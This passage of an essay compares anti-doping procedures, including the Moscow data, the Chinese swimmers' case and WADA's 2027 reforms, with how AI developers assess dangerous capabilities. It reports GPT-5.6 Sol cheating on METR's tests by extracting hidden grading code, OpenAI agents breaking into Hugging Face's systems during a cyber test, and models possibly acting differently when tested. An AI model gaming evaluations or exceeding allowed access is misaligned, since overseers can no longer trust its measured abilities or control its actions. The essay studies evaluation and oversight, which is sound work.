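The panel ruled on 17 December 2020 that the data were not authentic and that RUSADA had failed in its duty to deliver them. But it halved the penalties to two years and let athletes compete without first proving that they were clean. Uniforms could carry the word "Russia" if the words "neutral athlete" were equally prominent. The panel cited proportionality, in particular the need to encourage a new generation of Russian athletes to compete cleanly. It added that the shorter period did not mean it approved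 of what the Russian authorities had done.

A skier who was 12 at the time of the Sochi Games had no part in them, so the concern for young athletes is reasonable. But the ruling is a weak deterrent. Deleting the files may have saved many athletes from bans of up to four years, while the country's penalty was two years of competing under a neutral name.

Another problem was that the penalty fell on RUSADA, although a state investigative body controlled the laboratory. RUSADA's director, Yury Ganus, had publicly criticized the manipulation before he lost his job in August 2020. WADA could act against the Russian state only through RUSADA, because RUSADA had signed the Code and governments do not sign it.

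### Convictions from old data

The Moscow data still lead to sanctions. In November 2026 the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers* announced that four Russians had used trenbolone, methenolone and oxandrolone, the three steroids in Rodchenkov's cocktail. The evidence came from the Moscow database and McLaren's reports, and covered samples the rowers gave on 18 June and 18 July 2014. The database linked particular drugs to an athlete's sample on a given day, which the Duchess list could not do for Legkov.

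The four rowers were charged with use, which an organization can prove from records alone. Three received bans of two years and three months, starting in April 2021, when they learned of the case. All four lost their results from the summer of 2014 to the end of 2015. The bans had been over for almost three years when CAS's anti-doping division ruled on 13 April 2026, exactly five years after the case began. The rowers could still appeal.

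### Twenty-three swimmers in one hotel

No data were missing in the Chinese case. The fullest public account of it is *Investigation Report* (2024) by Eric Cottier, a former attorney general of the Swiss canton of Vaud, whom WADA hired that year to review its conduct. The account below follows that report.

China held a national swimming competition in Shijiazhuang from 31 December 2020 to 3 January 2021. Because of the pandemic there were no spectators, and the hotel where all the visiting teams stayed was closed to the public. Doping control officers took 60 urine samples from 39 swimmers. The Beijing laboratory found trimetazidine, the heart medicine in Kamila Valieva's sample, in 28 of them. Those 28 came from 23 swimmers from seven clubs.

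The readings were between 0.1 and 1.7 ng/mL, and 22 of the 28 were below 1. Valieva's was about 2.1 ng/mL. Trimetazidine has no threshold or minimum reporting level, so each reading was a violation and required a provisional suspension.

The samples took 11 days to reach the laboratory, which froze them for 30 days as a precaution against the virus and reported the results in mid-March. On 16 March the China Anti-Doping Agency (CHINADA) wrote to WADA that the cases were "abnormal" and that it would investigate with help from the public authorities. CHINADA did not notify the swimmers of their results or suspend them.

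The authorities took 910 samples from the hotel. They found traces of trimetazidine on carts that held containers of seasoning, in a kitchen drain and in a ventilation hood, but none in food. They could not find out how the drug got there. No staff member was known to be taking it, and the nearest factory that made it was more than 200 kilometers away.

CHINADA concluded that the swimmers had unknowingly eaten contaminated food. On 15 June 2021 it decided that they had committed no violation, and it closed the case.

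### Why WADA did not appeal

WADA had until 4 August to appeal to CAS. CHINADA had sent it the draft decision on 31 May and invited comments, but WADA did not reply. WADA told Cottier that it never comments on drafts, because an agency could use its comments against it in a later appeal.

Once the final decision arrived, WADA's scientists questioned CHINADA and consulted the company that developed the drug. The company put the smallest effective dose at 7.5 milligrams. Olivier Rabin, WADA's science director, estimated that the swimmers' readings required only "a few micrograms", less than a thousandth of that dose. He thought this was still rather a lot for contamination, and he was surprised that nobody on the hotel staff was taking the drug. His colleague Irene Mazzoni also found the explanation hard to believe, but neither could disprove it. WADA's outside lawyers thought an appeal had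 little chance, and WADA closed the case on 31 July.

WADA gave Cottier further reasons for not appealing. It would have accepted that the swimmers were not at fault, so it would not have asked for bans. CAS could not have ruled before the Tokyo Olympics, which had already begun. The swimmers would have lost only their results from a national competition that did not count for Olympic qualification, and WADA had never appealed just to have a dropped case recorded as a violation without fault.

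The international swimming federation, then called FINA and now World Aquatics, could also appeal. It filed a provisional appeal on 14 July and withdrew it a week later. Its scientific adviser, Jordi Segura, thought contamination was the most likely explanation. FINA had asked WADA to share its own intentions before that week was up, and Rabin had discussed the evidence with Segura. The federation's director told Cottier that, as far as he knew, it had never appealed a national agency's decision unless WADA did too, so this second right of appeal added less protection than it seemed to.

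### What the reviewers concluded

The New York Times and ARD made the story public in April 2024. Cottier had to determine whether WADA had favored China and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable. He found no sign of favoritism or outside interference and considered the decision reasonable. Forensic specialists from the University of Lausanne searched WADA's systems for him and found that the file was essentially complete.

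He was much more critical of the procedure. A sports lawyer who advised him called CHINADA's failure to notify the swimmers a fundamental violation of the rules. That failure led to the others, because without notice the swimmers could not be provisionally suspended, given a hearing or stripped of their results. Cottier agreed, and WADA did not dispute the point. He also criticized WADA for staying silent about the breach, and described its file as so disorganized that it hardly existed.

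World Aquatics appointed a committee to audit its handling of the case. In July 2024 the committee reported no mismanagement or cover-up by FINA. According to WADA, both reviews recommended that organizations other than the national agency test athletes more, especially before major events.

CHINADA (2024) overstated Cottier's final report when it said the report made clear that this was a case of group contamination. Cottier found the alternatives very unlikely, but he repeatedly declined to decide the cases themselves because that was CAS's job.

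His view that WADA would have needed an explanation at least as plausible as contamination in an appeal has two weaknesses. First, the presence of the drug was a violation whatever its source, so WADA could have won on that point without disputing the kitchen theory. Second, the source affected only the length of the bans, and the swimmers would have had to prove it, as Alberto Contador had to.

Cottier also thought it would have been disproportionate to bring 23 swimmers before CAS after six months in which they had none of the usual procedural rights. Concern for the swimmers was legitimate, but CHINADA had caused the problem by not notifying them. An agency should not be able to protect a decision from appeal by breaking the rules in reaching it.

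### What USADA and others dispute

Travis Tygart, the head of USADA, accused WADA and CHINADA of covering up the positive tests. He argued mainly that the swimmers should have been treated like other athletes. Even if they were blameless, the rules required CHINADA to notify them, suspend them, record the violations and disqualify their results. The Sports Examiner's *WADA investigators report shows CHINADA did not follow the rules* described the exchanges between USADA and WADA as a "ferocious war of words". WADA threatened legal action, and the United States later withheld its annual contribution to WADA.

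Some athletes agreed with Tygart. Swimming World's *Final Report on Chinese Doping Cases Casts Blame on CHINADA* links to an article in which the British swimmer Adam Peaty asked what had happened to strict liability. Other athletes had tested positive for the same drug and faced the normal rules. The American swimmer Madisyn Cox received a two-year ban after testing positive for trimetazidine in 2018, and CAS cut it to six months only after she traced the drug to a multivitamin.

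WADA's best reply is that it has treated other groups leniently too. It told Cottier that it had never appealed such a decision, including those about the 109 footballers in Mexico in 2011 and 14 tennis players who had stayed at one hotel in Acapulco. In most of these cases, it knew of no suspensions or hearings. But those cases involved drugs that farmers feed to livestock, whereas trimetazidine is a human medicine, and WADA knew of no earlier case of group contamination with it.

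Critics also question how independent Cottier was, since WADA chose him, paid him and wrote the questions he was asked to answer. The forensic search partly answers this objection, but it covered only WADA's files. Nobody from outside China has inspected the hotel or investigated it independently.

### How strong is the contamination theory?

Xavier Declèves, a pharmacology professor who advised Cottier, ruled out an effective dose during the competition. But he said the readings could also have come from a normal course of the drug that ended 5 to 11 days earlier. He could not say from the laboratory data alone which explanation was more likely.

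Other evidence favors contamination. If the swimmers had been doping, seven clubs would have had to give them the same drug and stop at nearly the same time. One swimmer who tested positive on all three days had tested negative on 22 December, and so would have had to start the drug after that test and stop by 27 or 28 December. Cottier called this just about possible on the company's figures, but CHINADA's experiment with volunteers suggested that the drug takes at least 11 days to fall to such levels.

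Cottier's summary of the test dates contains another clue, which he did not pursue.

| Date | Samples | Positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 21 | 8 | 38% |
| 2 January | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 3 January | 18 | 13 | 72% |

If the drug had been left over from December, positives should have become rarer as the days passed. Instead, the share of positives doubled on the last day. Eight swimmers went from negative to positive during the competition and three went from positive to negative, with one swimmer doing both. Declèves warned that one swimmer's sequence of results means little, because drinking more or less water can move a reading across the detection limit of 0.1 ng/mL. But dilution should move readings in both directions, not mainly from negative to positive. The numbers are small and different swimmers gave samples each day, so the pattern is only moderate evidence that the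 swimmers took in the drug during their stay. It would also fit tiny doses taken at the hotel, although the company's figures suggest that these would have had no effect.

The kitchen evidence is weak. Investigators found traces of 0.03 to 0.2 ng/mL. If the food had contained the drug at the higher level, a swimmer would have had to eat about 15 liters of it to take in 3 micrograms. This doesn't refute the theory, because investigators were measuring residues more than two months later, after the hotel had closed, reopened and refilled its containers. For the same reason, the traces cannot show how much of the drug was in the food in January.

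WADA also told Cottier about a later Chinese case in which cooking wine contained 2 micrograms of trimetazidine per milliliter. The wine's maker had used alcohol that a drug company had sold illegally after using it to produce the drug. Less than two milliliters of such wine would supply a 3-microgram dose. Cottier gave this account no weight because nobody had verified it, and nothing connects it to the hotel in Shijiazhuang.

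Another laboratory could still check the swimmers' samples, which the Beijing laboratory had kept as of 2024. Cottier considered sending them abroad for new analysis, but decided against it because nobody had alleged that the laboratory had made a mistake or falsified results. That reason seems too narrow, because Declèves could not interpret the day-to-day changes without a measure of how concentrated each urine sample was, such as creatinine. Another laboratory could have measured this and might have shown whether the drug was building up or fading.

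### The Independent Review Expert

Cottier doubted that the rules suited cases in which many athletes test positive together, and asked whether such cases needed their own procedure. In December 2024 WADA's Executive Committee unanimously approved reforms, according to WADA's *Working Group Cottier Report Implementation* (2024). They included a 21-day limit for telling athletes about a positive result and a new official, the Independent Review Expert. The expert's role is now in Article 7.8 of the 2027 Code, which every signatory must copy into its own rules word for word.

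The article applies when an agency wants to drop a positive result even though its initial review found no explanation for it. The agency must first notify the athlete and impose any mandatory suspension. It must then ask the expert whether "public policy or other compelling reasons" justify departing from the normal process, taking clean athletes into account. WADA and everyone else with a right to appeal must receive a copy of the request.

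Under WADA's *2027 International Standard for Results Management*, the agency sends its whole file in English and pays for the process. The expert can demand documents, order the agency to take particular investigative steps, and ask WADA or others for information. There is no hearing, and the expert should normally give an opinion within 20 days of receiving the complete file.

The opinion is only advice, and the agency makes its own decision. It sends the decision and the opinion to those who can appeal, and any appeal goes directly to CAS. If the agency did not consult the expert or dropped the case against the expert's advice, and CAS then finds a violation, the agency must pay the other side's costs and reasonable legal fees and may face proceedings for breaking the Code.

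WADA expects agencies to use the process only in the rarest cases. The main example in the Code's comment is a group of athletes who probably shared a contaminated source and could reasonably hope to show they were not at fault. That example closely matches CHINADA's account of the swimmers.

### Would it have changed 2021?

The swimmers would have known about their results by early April. They could have found their own experts and asked for their B samples to be tested. All 23, including the 12 on the shortlist for Tokyo, would have been suspended from the day of the notice. Under the 2027 rules, they could have asked CHINADA to lift the suspensions on the grounds that a finding of no fault was likely. The size of the group, the shared hotel and the kitchen traces would have given them a good case, and the Olympic swimming did not start until late July, so most could probably still have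 competed.

An expert outside China would also have examined the file in the spring, when WADA did little more than acknowledge one of CHINADA's letters and ask to be kept informed. The expert could have ordered an analysis of the B samples or asked for more tests in the kitchen. But the laboratory reported the positives ten weeks after the competition, so even an expert who acted quickly could not have recovered the food.

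The final result would probably have been much the same. An expert who followed the Code's example might well have approved closing the cases, and the swimmers would then have kept their results from Shijiazhuang. If the expert had insisted on the normal process, the cases would probably have ended in 23 violations without fault, no bans and no effect on the Tokyo medals. Even then, rivals might not have heard about the cases, because the Code gives the expert's opinion only to the parties who can appeal. WADA could publish these opinions without the athletes' names, which would make it much harder to accuse an agency of a cover-up.

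A larger gap is that the penalties for ignoring the process apply only after someone appeals and CAS finds a violation. In 2021 both WADA and FINA decided not to appeal, so CHINADA would have paid nothing under this article even if it had ignored the expert altogether. An appeal would be easy to win, since the drug was in the samples. But WADA never appeals just to turn a dropped case into a violation without fault, and it would have to give up that practice.

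Article 7.8 would not have helped in the Moscow case, because it applies only after a laboratory has reported a positive result. The new Article 5.2.7, which WADA added in response to the two reviews of the swimmers' case, is more useful there. It bars anyone from unduly restricting testing by organizations other than the athlete's national agency. Those organizations can send the samples to a laboratory in another country.

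## Applying the rules to a borderline AI capability result

CHINADA could close the swimmers' cases because it ran the inquiry itself, and neither WADA nor FINA appealed. An AI developer has even more control over a finding about its own model, and outsiders generally cannot appeal it. Three models from 2026 show how this works when the evidence is unclear.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: one set of tests, three results

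METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access provided by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

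METR caught the model cheating more often than it had caught any public model tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
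| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The CAS panel in Andrus Veerpalu's case was similarly concerned about excluded samples, but METR disclosed what it had left out and why that mattered.

The standard rule makes sense if the question is whether the model can do software work as instructed. But a model that breaks into the material used to grade it has shown some of the skill that a cybersecurity threshold is meant to detect. The right scoring rule therefore depends on the threshold, and evaluators need to set the rule before they see the results, as WADA does for laboratories in its Technical Documents.

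METR concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, which covers fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This was an outside opinion, and it was up to OpenAI to decide the model's level.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential information, and it did not change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. By contrast, a doping laboratory does not need the athlete's permission to report a result.

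### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, described the evidence as "preliminary". On 1 September, the company concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

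OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of the protected area of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

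This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. But the first condition requires "many" systems. OpenAI described only a few and did not define "many", so a developer that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that the condition was not met.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who decides and may do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. Employees can raise concerns about violations of the framework, but nobody outside the company can appeal.

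The framework also calls for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. While the finding was undecided, OpenAI paused some work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It then announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient on the same day, so the halt was never publicly in effect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's broad release two days later. An outsider might dispute whether the framework allowed this sequence, but no tribunal could have heard the complaint.

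### Claude Opus 5.5: over one threshold, under the next

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. In its summary of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic (2026) treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

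Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having the CB-1 capability as a precaution, because the model was about as capable as earlier ones that the company had treated the same way. In its summary of another recent model, Anthropic had acknowledged that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold.

For CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts. Other specialists might have weighed the same weaknesses differently.

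The finding on automated AI research was much easier to settle. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 percent on a set of engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and the company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85 percent. Even if the test had only 100 independent problems, the standard error at 85 percent would be less than 4 points, so chance could not explain the 29-point gap.

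Anthropic made all these decisions itself, although it reported that METR's testing supported its conclusion about AI research. Under its policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has been able since April 2026 to request external review of the company's risk reports, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that a third party must also review a report if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the report is significantly redacted. These reviews cover whole reports, and an outsider who disputes the CB-2 finding cannot start one.

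Both companies can also change a threshold while people are arguing about it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in the middle of its inquiry into Astra. In February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, although a crossing was hard to rule out, and later redefined the threshold. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, records a new wording of CB-2 that Anthropic called a clarification. The companies may have had good reasons for each change, but athletes at least know which edition of the Code applies to their samples.

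### What a doping-style procedure would add

No regulator has adopted the procedure below, and no published work appears to compare the two fields at length. The procedure's application of doping rules to AI and its numerical examples are therefore inferences. The laws, company policies and draft agreements it refers to are real.

| Doping rule | Nearest AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
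| Accredited laboratories, checked with disguised samples | Outside evaluators such as METR | Accreditation and disguised models of known ability |
| Sealed B sample | Secure hardware that could confirm which model is being tested | A duty to deposit a copy |
| Presumptions with shifting burdens | The EU's presumption based on training compute | A presumption about capability tests |
| Decision limit | Scores that companies choose as warning signs | A common margin for error |
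| Three-expert opinion | Company red teams and the EU's scientific panel | Separate opinions from experts who do not know the developer |
| Provisional suspension | OpenAI's own restrictions on Astra | Someone else who can impose or lift them |
| Outside opinion before closing a case | External review of some Anthropic reports | A duty that covers individual findings |
| Appeal to CAS | EU courts, for decisions by the European Commission | A tribunal that hears the evidence afresh |

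Suppose a law restricts models that can carry out certain cyberattacks, and a developer's new model is close to the threshold. The developer would have to send it to an accredited evaluator, which would report to the developer and the regulator at the same time.

### Testing the evaluators

A regulator could accredit evaluators by testing them on models whose abilities it already knew. It could train a model to carry out an attack only when the prompt contains a password, then check whether an evaluator without the password could elicit the ability. This would test elicitation, the step most likely to produce a false negative. The regulator could also send a weak model that had memorized answers to published tests. Calling that model dangerous would be a false positive.

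The regulator would need to disguise its test models, as WADA does with its double-blind samples, because evaluators would try harder if they knew it was checking them. Developers would have to submit these models as their own, with ordinary paperwork and access. Evaluators might still recognize a model from its style, so the regulator would need to alter familiar models or train new ones. A dozen test models a year would, like WADA's samples, mainly expose evaluators that regularly miss abilities.

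ISO/IEC 42006, an international accreditation standard published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. Certification shows that a company has procedures for managing risk, but not whether anyone has correctly measured what its models can do.

Staffing would also be a problem. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) compares the pay of international arms inspectors, about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior machine learning engineers at leading AI companies may earn. An accredited evaluator that paid inspectors' salaries would struggle to keep people skilled enough to find a model's limits.

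### Keeping a sealed copy of the model

As a counterpart to the B sample, the developer could deposit an encrypted copy of the model with the regulator before testing. The deposit would include the settings and tools that the first evaluator used. It would also need a version with few or no safety refusals, like the one OpenAI gave METR, because otherwise the second evaluator might measure how often the model refuses instead of what it can do.

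Developers would worry that a deposited copy could leak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a partial answer, the trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's sensitive data. The evaluator could use it to check that the model under test was the one the developer was training or selling. But existing chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states, and the paper cautions that even if the security works, the science of evaluation is still immature.

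Unlike a urine sample, a deposited model is not used up by testing, so as many evaluators as necessary could test it. But giving them all the same tasks would repeat one weakness of the B sample. If the answers were in the training data, every evaluator would get the same inflated score, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. The second evaluator should therefore use new tasks of similar difficulty. If the developer continued training the model, it would have to deposit a new copy before release.

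### The EU's presumption about compute

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, already combines a presumption with a right to rebut it. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that Article 51 ties to high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps.

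Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk, but if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its classification. The presumption resembles a minimum reporting level more than a decision limit, because it sorts models by an estimated quantity that is only a rough indicator of how dangerous they are.

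The Act also does not return the burden of proof to the regulator, whereas the anti-doping Code returns it to the anti-doping organization once an athlete shows that a laboratory error could reasonably have caused her result. A law on capability tests could copy the Code. Suppose an accredited evaluator reports that a developer's model scored above the limit, and the records show that some tasks accidentally included the solutions. The developer would have to show that this error could reasonably have produced the score. The regulator could answer by removing those tasks and showing that the score was still above the limit.

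Someone who thinks a finding is too low should be able to use the same steps. An authorized public body might show that the evaluator gave the model fewer attempts than the protocol required, and that this could have hidden the ability. The developer would then have to show that the full number of attempts would have made no difference.

### A worked decision limit

Suppose the law restricts models that complete at least half of a defined set of attack tasks, and the evaluator uses 100 independent tasks. For a model whose true success rate is 50 percent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. Under WADA's formula, the decision limit would be 50 + 1.645 × 5, or 58.2 percent. A model that completed 56 of the tasks would fall below that limit and escape the restriction.

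With 400 tasks, the standard error is 2.5 points and the limit is 54.1 percent. A score of 56 percent is above the limit, so the evaluator would report it. A precautionary rule would instead subtract the margin from the 50 percent threshold, so the model would have to score below 45.9 percent to avoid restrictions.

| | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Limit with the margin added | 58.2% | 54.1% |
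| Limit with the margin subtracted | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| Score of 56%, margin added | Not reported | Reported |
| Score of 56%, margin subtracted | Reported | Reported |
| Chance of reporting a model whose true rate is 60%, margin added | 62% | 99% |

The choice of rule also affects whether a developer that wants to avoid a report would prefer a small test or a large one. If the evaluator adds the margin to the threshold, a small test helps the developer because its margin is wide. If the evaluator subtracts the margin, a large test helps. Under the second rule, for example, a score of 44 percent would trigger restrictions after 100 tasks but not after 400. A regulator could prevent developers from exploiting the first rule by setting a maximum standard error, as WADA does for salbutamol. A maximum of 2.5 points would require about 400 independent tasks.

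Many AI tests contain several versions of the same problem, so the tasks are less independent than they look. Suppose the 400 tasks are 80 groups of five, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error rises by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), from 2.5 points to 4.3. The limit becomes 57.1 percent, so the score of 56 is no longer reportable. Running 100 tasks four times each has a similar problem, because the repeat runs do not show how the model would do on other tasks.

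The margin matters even more for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under METR's standard scoring rule, the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 40 hours. Suppose a law set a threshold of 20 hours. An evaluator that reported a model only if its whole interval was above the threshold would not report Sol. An evaluator that cleared a model only if its whole interval was below the threshold would restrict Sol. Neither rule determines how to score the cheating.

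No statistical margin accounts for weak elicitation either. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts keep appearing. Results from the disguised models could be used to correct for this. If evaluators typically measured only nine tenths of a disguised model's known success rate, a measured 50 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 56 percent. Anti-doping laboratories make a similar adjustment, in the athlete's favor, when a urine sample is concentrated.

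### Three experts on one model

Some thresholds, such as CB-2, have no score. A regulator could send the red-team records to three specialists working separately, as WADA's passport procedure does with a blood profile at a later stage. It could remove the names of the model and developer and mix in records from weaker models and human advisers. If the specialists rated a weak model as dangerous, the regulator would know not to rely on their rating of the new one.

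The passport procedure requires all three experts to agree before anyone can charge an athlete. Copying this rule would make it hard to restrict a dangerous model. Suppose each expert recognizes a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three would then flag a dangerous model about 51 percent of the time and a safe one 0.1 percent of the time.

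| Experts who must flag the model | Dangerous models restricted | Safe models restricted |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |
| At least two | 90% | 3% |
| At least one | 99% | 27% |

On these figures, a majority looks like a reasonable compromise, but real experts would make some of the same mistakes, and the regulator would have to estimate the error rates from the disguised records.

Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a standing scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The Commission can then investigate, and it can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if the developer used less compute than the presumption requires. The panel's alert is closer to a flag in the passport system than to the experts' final opinion, because the Commission makes the decision.

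### Restrictions while a finding is open

OpenAI's response to its own doubts about Astra is the closest parallel to a provisional suspension. On 7 August it paused internal work that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all uses of Astra in which the model could take actions. It had also paused certain training for two weeks after a separate incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, four days before it classified Astra as Critical.

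OpenAI accepted these burdensome restrictions before it was sure of the finding, but it also decided for itself when to lift them. Under a doping-style rule, the restrictions would start automatically with the evaluator's report, and a regulator would lift them only if the developer showed that it was likely to win its challenge. The developer should have a right to a hearing within weeks, since competitors could overtake its model during a long wait.

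The restrictions would have to cover more than release. A suspended runner cannot harm her rivals just by training, but an AI agent can do harm inside the company that built it or during a test, as the Hugging Face incident showed. OpenAI addressed this risk with Astra by isolating test environments and limiting access to networks and tools. An evaluator handling a sealed copy would need to take the same precautions.

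### Closing a case, and appealing

Article 7.8 of the 2027 Code requires an outside opinion before an agency drops an unexplained positive result. An equivalent rule for AI would apply when a developer wanted to clear a model after it scored near the limit, or after the developer admitted it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. The independent expert would see the full test records and could order more tests. The developer could reject the expert's advice, but would have to publish the advice along with its reasons for rejecting it. OpenAI's current framework allows its advisory group to seek an independent expert's opinion but does not require it.

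The developer could then appeal, arguing that the finding was too high. A public safety body, acting as WADA does in doping cases, could appeal on the grounds that it was too low. The tribunal would look at the evidence afresh and could send the sealed copy to another evaluator.

EU law gives developers much narrower review. If the Commission classifies a model on its own initiative or after an alert, the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months, but only with new reasons. The developer can also sue in the EU courts, but on complex technical questions they generally look for clear errors and are reluctant to replace the Commission's judgment. This puts the developer closer to the runner's position before the Swiss court than before CAS.

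In disputes between governments, one government must first be willing to accuse another. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member state demand an inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that states have been unwilling to demand these inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. They propose that an AI treaty organization inspect automatically when monitoring shows unusual computing activity. If doping appeals had a similar automatic trigger, WADA and FINA would not have decided whether to appeal the Chinese swimmers' cases.

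*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), the best-developed draft agreement on advanced AI, avoids disputes over capability by limiting training compute. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors would count chips and check how their owners used them, so disputes would be about how much compute was used, not how hard someone had tried to elicit an ability. But better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same compute, so the council that governs the agreement would have to keep revising the limits. The council's first members would be the United States and China, the two countries most likely to accuse each other of exceeding those limits.

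## Where the comparison with AI fails

Anti-doping rules were written for measuring drugs in urine, and a regulator would have to change some of them to measure an AI model's abilities. The need for states to consent is a deeper problem, because without it there may be no procedure at all.

### A low score does not show that an ability is absent

Once an athlete seals her sample bottles, the amount of steroid in them is fixed. Two good laboratories should measure roughly the same amount, but two evaluators can get very different results from the same AI model.

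ARC Prize gives an example in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The organization runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. It tested Astra with two versions of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to keep Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long conversations.

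| Reasoning effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a law set a threshold of 80 percent on a test like this, Astra would be well below it with one harness and well above it with the other. The decision limit in the worked example allowed about 8 points for chance with 100 tasks, and no margin of that kind could cover the 37-point gap between the harnesses.

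The developer may also know about a setting that the evaluator has missed. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) disputed a low score for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had good reason to look for the problem because it wanted a higher score. If a high score brought restrictions, a developer would be better off saying nothing. A regulator should require developers to disclose the settings they use in their own products, and evaluators should test with them.

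An evaluation's result also depends on how much computing the evaluator pays for. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied how much a model could use on each task, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Models run out of tokens first on long tasks, so a low limit hides the abilities that matter most. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

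AISI's remedy is to test at several limits and see whether scores level off. If they are still rising when testing stops, they are only lower bounds. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model leveled off within its usual limit, so a low score there is better evidence of a real weakness.

Doping tests have a milder version of this problem, and a better-equipped laboratory's positive result counts even if another laboratory would have missed the trace. AI rules could similarly count one evaluator's success even if another had failed. A negative finding should record the harness and the token limit, because a claim about ability that omits them is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). The finding should also expire when better tools appear.

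A model might also behave differently if it recognized that it was being tested.

### Who should bear the risk of error

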